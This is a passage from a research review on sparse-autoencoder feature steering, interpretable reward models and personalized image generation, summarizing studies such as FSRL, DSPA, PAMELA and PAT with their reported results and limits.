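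| Autoencoder features, new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The nearly threefold improvement they describe comes from comparing their filtered features with the original test. Their own test gave higher scores even without the filter, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings varied. In their own test, the filter improved the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

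The filter also makes the comparison with other methods uneven, because the filtered score covers only concepts whose features passed, while the other methods had to handle every concept. In a broader sample, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of features. If the feature for a style fails the test, this method gives no control over that style, whereas a user can name any style in a prompt.

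The output score could be especially unsuitable for style because it relies on characteristic words. A feature for hair promotes obvious words, but a feature for understatement or long sentences may not. Arad and colleagues tested individual features and left combinations to future work.

Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score, but it added only modestly to their gains from human-written tags. Better labels may therefore explain more of the recent improvement than the output score does. Jørgensen and Hansen also call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products. The dispute on AxBench is mostly about how far autoencoders trail prompting.

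### A feature's label and its effect

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active but poorly predict what steering with that feature will do. Xie found three features whose labels concerned JSON, a data format. Steering with each produced the correct format 44, 26 and 0 percent of the time, while steering with an average-difference vector reached 98 percent. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt reached 67 percent.

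Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that a feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a feature that is active when the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings. They asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" and varied the strength from −1,000 to 1,000. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature reduced that share to 34 percent at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, although the feature's label suggests that the share should have stayed high. At 500, the model often wrote in a meditative voice, calling itself "deep in contemplation and introspection".

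Most of those answers soon became repetitive. Only 12 of 96 avoided repeated phrases and kept a varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Turning down a feature in Gemma 2 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share with a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 percent. Nearly 89 percent of these answers still passed the same check for repetition and vocabulary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other that switched the voice while keeping the text coherent. Such switches may be uncommon, although many of the features made the text incoherent before a new voice could appear.

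Their experiments also show that the effects of separate features don't reliably predict their combined effect. Turning down any one of three Qwen features didn't damage recipes or instructions for changing a tire. Turning down all three by the same amount often produced text laid out like a recipe, but with nonsense in place of the ingredients. One example began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

The combined push was almost twice as strong, so the team also tested random directions that disturbed the activations about as much. Nonsense placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three features turned down, 6 of 2,400 with random directions, and none of 360 with five other sets of three features. Those five sets did damage the writing in other ways.

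Common automatic checks, which look for repeated words and very short answers, can miss some of this damage. They found no failures at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level. This suggests that steering can narrow a model's vocabulary while the output still passes as fluent, although it measures variety within a text rather than between texts.

### Literary prose

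Studies of literary writing provide even less evidence that steering gives writers useful control. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) aimed to steer GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model, toward the prose of Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener". Without using an autoencoder, Enkhbayar identified individual neurons that were more active on Melville by comparing the model's activations on the story with those on GPT-4's imitations of it.

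Amplifying the top neurons shortened the average word from 5.2 to 4.6 letters and lengthened the average sentence from 18 to 22 words. It also made commas and semicolons more common. These changes fit the paper's description of Melville's style, but they come from three prompts and no readers judged the results.

The sample texts are less encouraging. In one case, steering toward Melville moved the model away from his own wording. Given the story's opening words, the unsteered model continued with Melville's phrase "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men", and most of its continuation follows the original almost word for word. The steered model wrote "a queer set of men" instead.

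Another experiment turned off the neurons that best distinguished the story from the imitations. If those neurons produced the style, turning them off should have lowered the style score. Turning off 50 in one layer instead raised it from 0.793 to 0.997, while turning off neurons across four layers lowered it by about 21 percent. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose don't necessarily help produce it, which agrees with Arad and colleagues' distinction. But the paper is weak evidence for this, partly because it gives the largest difference between the two texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another.

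In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to study a model they had trained to write books. They started from a 14-billion-parameter base model because they think training as a helpful assistant discourages the deception and ambiguity that fiction needs. They then used about 6,000 public-domain books to train it to expand a request into a plan and the plan into a complete book.

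The autoencoder analysis looks for features that correspond to recurring operations in writing a book. It tests whether changing a feature makes the model more likely to choose one next word over another. This can help explain how the model writes, but it doesn't show that a reader would notice a difference in a chapter.

The paper's main results are for the trained model without steering. A language model extracted information from the first chapters the trained model wrote, and fixed rules determined whether each chapter passed seven tests based on narrative theory. For example, 32 percent of the trained model's chapters left an important mystery open, compared with under 8 percent for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The training produced this difference. None of the seven tests compares one book with another, so they can't measure whether the model's books are more varied than those of models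 that lose variety in post-training.

Zierstek and colleagues also argue that language models can't reliably tell good writing from bad. If they are right, the coherence and fluency scores in the steering studies are weak evidence of literary quality. The objection matters less for simple traits such as capitals or bullet points, which a language model can easily recognize.

### Steering toward varied opinions

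The best evidence that steering can make text models more pluralistic comes from work on opinions rather than fiction. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025), steering vectors built from only 50 samples brought two base models' answers closer to the spread of human opinion.

For each perspective, such as that of right-leaning Reddit users, the team built a vector by comparing the autoencoder's activations for the same questions with and without a comment written from that perspective. Language models wrote the comments, so the vectors reflect a model's portrayal of each group's views.

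The test used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and measured the distance between the model's answers and people's (lower is better):

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.345 | 0.414 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 | 0.290 |
| Steering, 50 samples | 0.291 | 0.289 |
| Comments supplied for every question | 0.245 | 0.239 |

On Gemma, putting three examples in the prompt gave almost the same distance as steering. But the steered model scored 42.4 out of 100 at identifying the most common human answer, compared with 1.2 for the prompted model, so a model can have a low distance and still give poor answers.

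Supplying comments for every question worked best on both models. With steering, however, people give feedback only once, on a small sample, which could suit a community that can't comment on every request. Luo and colleagues warn that steering produced more nonsensical output than combining the unsteered model's predictions from different perspectives.

This approach gives each perspective its own vector and combines the predictions afterward, so no single response has to express every perspective. That largely avoids the problem that Subbiah and colleagues found when they added several vectors to the same text. Averaging predictions makes sense for a survey question with fixed answers, but it would probably blur a story. A closer equivalent for fiction would be to write a separate story with each vector, which none of these studies tried.

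## Letting users see and choose the preferences

Users of a preference-tuned generator rarely know which preferences shaped it, and in most of the steering experiments the researchers picked the properties. Some newer methods can help users see or make these choices by describing what raters rewarded, optimizing a preference objective through labeled features, or predicting one person's taste. So far, these methods make preferences easier to see than to control. Models of one person's taste bring real but mostly modest gains. An image experiment shows that steering can halve the variety of a generator's output, as preference tuning can.

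### Describing what raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use sparse autoencoders to describe the datasets that train language models on human choices. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn both responses in a pair into embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train an autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the property, and a negative value means that response B does.
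2. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs with large values. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if these answers correlate significantly with its values.
3. Estimate how well each feature predicts the raters' choices.

The last step uses the formula

P(A preferred) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and b is the effect of interest. Including ℓ keeps a general liking for long answers from distorting the result.

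The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so they show which preferences a dataset could record. For example, raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they answered. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in topic. The people who generate the options limit what raters can express. Raters could not show a taste for woodblock prints, for example, if every pair of pictures in a dataset were photographs.

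Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. These are some of the changes in a response's predicted win rate when it has a given property, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Property | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A joke instead of advice | +3 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 |
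| Community Alignment | Recommending off-the-beaten-path options | −7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizing sustainability | −34 |

Jokes make people more likely to choose a response on Reddit but less likely to choose it in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone makes them less likely to choose it in PRISM. The setting may explain much of this, since a joke that suits a Reddit thread may not suit a request for help. But developers often combine such datasets, and Slocum and colleagues' result suggests that tuning on the mixture could exaggerate whichever preference accounts for more of the choices.

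The result for sustainability shows why people should read the examples behind a feature. Movva and colleagues found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation for the result, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves at the center or on the left politically. A reward model could still learn to mark the topic down even where it is relevant. The same could happen to an unusual art style that raters saw only in pictures where nobody had asked for it.

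The descriptions are incomplete. On average, the features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting choices, but the share was 93 percent for LMArena and 30 percent for HH-RLHF. In 60 percent of 5,000 comparisons, at least one active feature matched the rater's written explanation, compared with 33 percent for random inactive features.

### Editing a reward model's preferences

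A developer who dislikes one of these preferences can change the data. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, raters often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), and its accuracy on the other tests didn't change significantly.

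The edit worked by overriding people's votes. Overriding votes is easy to defend for dangerous requests, but a developer could use the same tool to reverse votes for harsh music or gloomy pictures. If developers published the list of features they edited, outsiders could at least object.

The team also tried accounting for individual preferences. In Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight for this one feature from 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but it came from a single number per person, which that person could read.

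*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model. Each active feature adds its activation times a weight to the score. If a response activates a "joke" feature at a level of 2, raising the weight from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 2 points to its score, while responses without the feature keep theirs. This would be a direct way to edit taste, provided the feature labels are accurate. A changed reward model affects users only after someone tunes a generator on it, so neither this method nor the label swaps show what happens to the variety of a generator's output.

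### Preference training through labeled features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, train a model on preferences without changing its weights. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), adds a small adapter to one layer of Gemma 2. For each word or word fragment, the adapter reads the activation x and decides how much to raise or lower every feature in an existing autoencoder:

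u = Wx + b

v = sign(u) · max(|u| − τ, 0)

Training determines W, b and the thresholds τ. If a feature's threshold is 0.5, a u of 0.8 raises the feature by 0.3, a u of −0.8 lowers it by 0.3, and a u of 0.2 leaves it unchanged. The autoencoder then turns v into a change in the activations. This change can differ from word to word, which ordinary steering vectors don't allow.

The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, so the preferences were not directly those of people. The training loss comes from SimPO, a relative of DPO:

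−log σ( (β/|c|) log p(c) − (β/|r|) log p(r) − γ )

c and r are the chosen and rejected responses, |c| and |r| are their lengths, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. The loss has no reference model, so it has no KL penalty. A separate term penalizes changing many features at once.

A language model sorted the features by their labels. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety, while "style" features concerned formatting and punctuation, not literary voice. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter raised the style share of active features from 19 to about 50 percent and lowered the alignment share from 23 to about 13 percent. The shares changed in the same directions on the 9-billion-parameter model.

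Switching off the adapter's changes to style features roughly doubled the smaller model's loss, from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to alignment features raised the loss only to 2.63. The difference was smaller on the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter satisfied the objective mainly by changing presentation.

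They also compared FSRL with ordinary tuning of all the weights. The preference loss is the closest thing to a reward here, and lower is better. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers:

| | Untuned | All weights tuned | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B: preference loss | 6.99 | 2.19 | 2.58 |
| 2B: math accuracy | 53.5% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| 2B: win rate | 8.5% | – | 1.0% |
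| 9B: preference loss | 6.09 | 2.74 | 2.46 |
| 9B: math accuracy | 75.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| 9B: win rate | 34.7% | – | 0.2% |

FSRL therefore came close to full tuning on the objective, and beat it on the larger model, but its writing became much less coherent. The table has no win rates for the fully tuned models, so it can't show how much more coherent their writing was. Full tuning also severely reduced the smaller model's math performance, so not every loss at that size is specific to steering.

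Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because its training had no KL penalty. When they trained new adapters that couldn't change style features, the larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6 percent. They present FSRL as a way to diagnose preference training, and it is much more convincing for that than for making a usable model. Even the diagnosis is uncertain, because an adapter confined to one layer may rely on formatting more than full tuning does.

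### A closer contest between steering and DPO

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, got much better text from feature steering. Their method first uses a set of preference pairs to record which features are more common in rejected responses to each kind of prompt. For each new prompt, it looks up the 16 features most associated with rejection and turns them down, but only at words where they are already active.

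The team compared this with DPO on the same three models, using the same data. These are average scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations from 1 to 10:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 |
| Fixed set of steered features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
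| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |

DSPA and DPO performed about equally well on the Gemma models, and DPO was clearly better on Qwen. With only 250 preference pairs, DSPA scored higher on all three models, although by just 0.04 points on the smallest. Wedgwood and colleagues tuned DPO's settings only lightly, so a developer might get better results by tuning it further. Steering the same features for every prompt made the text worse than no steering, so much of DSPA's success seems to come from adapting to each prompt.

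Building DSPA's lookup table for Qwen took about a fifteenth of the time DPO took, on one graphics chip instead of four. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the autoencoders, and Luo and colleagues warn that training one from scratch can take more compute than tuning a small adapter.

The features that DSPA most often turned down again had little to do with subject matter. Of the top 50, 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler and polite openings, and only 5 concerned content. In a random sample of features, 15 concerned conversation and 18 concerned content. FSRL relied on formatting, yet only one of DSPA's top 50 features concerned structure. The two studies used closely related models and versions of the same dataset, so the results of a feature analysis may depend on the method used to select features.

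DSPA pools everyone's choices, which can still hurt a minority. Once a feature is among the 16 selected, the method turns it down by the same amount whether the raters were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. People can log each change and switch it off, which isn't possible with DPO's weight changes. But the comparison didn't measure diversity, so it's unclear which method made the answers more alike.

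### Steering that copies a tuned image generator

Diversity does appear in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* by Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), who tested how much of a tuned image generator's improvement a few fixed vectors could reproduce. They froze the original model and added the same vectors for every prompt, choosing them to make each denoising step match the tuned model's as closely as possible. Across six tuned image models, the vectors recovered 90 to 96 percent of the gain in reward.

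One of these models was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore. Preference tuning and steering each reduced within-prompt diversity to 52 percent of its original level. Steering also reproduced the tuned model's loss of color variation almost exactly. In a test with 25 raters, the raters preferred the steered images in 51 percent of comparisons with the tuned model's images and 64 percent of comparisons with the original model's.

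This is the closest known experiment to a comparison of the two methods on one creative model, but it doesn't test feature steering in the full sense, because the vectors have no labels and nobody chose them for a recognizable property. The team fitted them to imitate a model that had already lost variety, so it isn't surprising that they reduced variety too. The result does show that leaving the weights unchanged isn't enough to protect diversity. As with sliders, it also matters whether every image gets the same adjustment.

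The team also trained vectors directly on the reward, without a tuned model to copy. These achieved 104 percent of the tuned model's gain in PickScore. The diversity figures cover only the vectors trained to copy a tuned model, so it would be useful to measure diversity for the directly trained ones too.

If fixed vectors can reproduce most of the tuning, the tuning mostly redirects abilities the original generator already had, and the lost variety may be recoverable. Vectors did worse at reproducing training that taught the generator new subjects, recovering only 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness for six fictional people. This fits the Fanar team's distinction between preference and knowledge.

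### Predicting one person's taste in images

All these methods still serve preferences that many people share. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, model each person's preferences instead. Their dataset, PAMELA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images made by Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Each image was rated by 15 of the roughly 200 participants, so the data show directly where tastes differ.

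Their predictor combines the image and prompt with the person's age, gender and other background details, plus a list of numbers learned from that person's ratings. For someone new, it uses 15 images the person has rated to find the five most similar people in the training data, then blends their numbers. An unusual person therefore gets a mixture of other people's tastes, which could serve a minority poorly if none of its members are in the data.

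For new users, the predictor picked the image a person had rated higher 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for HPSv3. Many of the pairs had nearly equal ratings, and accuracy approached 80 percent when the team excluded those pairs. The predictor led HPSv3 by only about a quarter of a point at predicting average taste, so most of the two-point gain probably comes from personalization.

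Cases where two people preferred different images are a harder test. In these cases, the predictor was right 61.4 percent of the time for people in its training data and 55.2 percent for new people, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It seems to predict shared preferences much better than individual differences.

To personalize pictures, the team has a language model write 20 versions of a prompt, generates an image from each, and keeps the version with the highest predicted rating. This repeats for up to five rounds, and the generator doesn't change. The user study had 7,650 comparisons, covering 18 prompts and six people's tastes. The ratings work like chess ratings:

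| Images optimized for | Rating |
|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Nothing (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, another general score | 922 |

The gap between the top two rows means people would choose the image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54 percent of the time. Personalization helped, but images optimized for another participant achieved nearly half of the improvement over the original prompt. The six participants were also in the training data, so a new user might benefit less.

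Images optimized for HPSv3 did worse than unoptimized images, which is more evidence against using it as a target. Maerten and colleagues also generated images for different age groups and found that those for younger people had more saturated colors. They infer that general reward models reflect the taste of whichever group dominated the ratings. This is plausible because HPSv3's raters were mostly young, but the evidence is a set of sample images from the team's own predictor.

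A personal model can also override what the user asked for. One prompt described floating, mossy rocks "inspired by surrealist art", and PAMELA moved the picture toward photorealism. The team counts this as a success because people disliked the artificial look of the original, though someone who wanted surrealist art might disagree.

### How little feedback may be enough

A user who had to rate hundreds of pictures first would probably give up. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, reduce the work by giving everyone the same 50 dimensions of taste and learning only how much each person cares about them. They started with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and color palettes, and used an ordinary autoencoder to compress them. A person's reward for an image is then

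r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

where s₁ to s₅₀ are the image's scores and the λs are the person's weights. The method, called PAT, fits the weights to the person's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each weight is a shared value plus a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviations small unless the choices support them. With little data, the prediction stays near the average taste.

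The team tested PAT on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image choices. PAT predicted about 77 percent of the choices it hadn't seen. Personal weights were at least 5.5 percentage points more accurate than one set of weights for everybody in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training choices, so a few minutes of picking between pairs might be enough for a useful profile. These users' choices had also helped refine the shared scores, and without that step accuracy was about 2.5 points lower.

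PAT generates a picture by adjusting the starting noise to raise the personal reward, as ReNO does for general rewards. Its pictures beat those of unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0 percent of comparisons. Pictures made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7 percent. GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons from each user's recorded choices, so the users themselves did not confirm that they liked the pictures.

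PAT's shared dimensions also limit whose taste it can represent, much as CLIP limits which styles SliderSpace can find.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, a model that describes a user's taste in words. It explains the user's earlier choices, writes criteria for that user, and scores new images against them. Its accuracy rose as the number of examples grew from one to eight. On the team's own benchmark, with records from 75 users, its accuracy was 85 percent, compared with 68 percent for the best general reward model. On Pick-a-Pic it was only 62 to 64 percent, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

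### What people can inspect, change and undo

The systems differ a great deal in the control they could give:

| System | What people can inspect | What they can change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Properties that raters rewarded | Labels, or a person's weight for one property | Restore the labels and retrain, or reset the weight |
| FSRL | Features the adapter raises or lowers | Which features it may use | Remove the adapter |
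| DSPA | Features turned down at each word | Number of features and strength | Switch it off |
| PAMELA | The rewritten prompt | Their ratings, or the prompt | Use the original prompt |
| PAT | 50 numerical weights | Their choices, or the weights | Generate without the reward |
| PIGReward | Criteria in plain words | The example choices | Use the original prompt |

PIGReward's criteria and PAMELA's prompts are the easiest for an ordinary user to read, though a written criterion may not accurately explain why the model selected an image. PAT's weights are exact, but each dimension blends many attributes, so a user would struggle to tell what any one dimension means. FSRL and DSPA expose the most detail, but in a form that mainly helps developers.

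Commercial tools have mostly offered control without much explanation. In 2024, Midjourney introduced personalization, which lets users build a taste profile by choosing between images. In 2025, Suno added sliders for how unusual a song should be and how closely it should follow the requested style. These controls are easy to use and to reverse, but they don't show which internal features they affect. Anthropic came closer in May 2024, when it briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned far up. Users could see its effect but couldn't choose another feature. No major closed image or music generator is known to let users browse and adjust its internal features.

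### Can personal tuning trap people in their past taste?

A profile built from old choices can only reflect what a person has already seen. Someone who has never heard a ghazal can't have rated one, and a music service that optimizes for their history may never play them one. Each new choice then comes from a narrower selection and confirms the profile. Movva and colleagues raise a similar worry about echo chambers, and suggest personalizing only low-risk properties, such as the use of paragraphs or lists, and not political ones. This line is harder to draw for art, because style is what users would want to personalize.

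There is some evidence that images for a single prompt become less varied. Maerten and colleagues ran their optimization twice for the same people, with different random prompt suggestions each time. One user's plain request for concrete walls and houseplants produced a weathered wall in a mystical forest both times. Another user got low angles and vibrant colors both times. The team fairly presents this as proof that the predictor has found a stable taste, but it also means that a user who asks again may get much the same picture. The researchers kept the generator's random seed fixed, so ordinary use would be somewhat more varied.

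None of these studies followed people over time, so it is unknown whether their taste narrows. A trial could give one group fully personalized images for several months and another group a mix in which every fifth image ignores their profile. Researchers could then compare the variety of images each group saw and ask both groups to rate unfamiliar styles.

Images made for other people could be a good source for that mix. Participants in the PAMELA study liked these only slightly less than images made for themselves, and more than images from the original prompt. Occasionally using a stranger's profile would therefore reduce a user's satisfaction only slightly, and it might show them a style they would not have thought to request.
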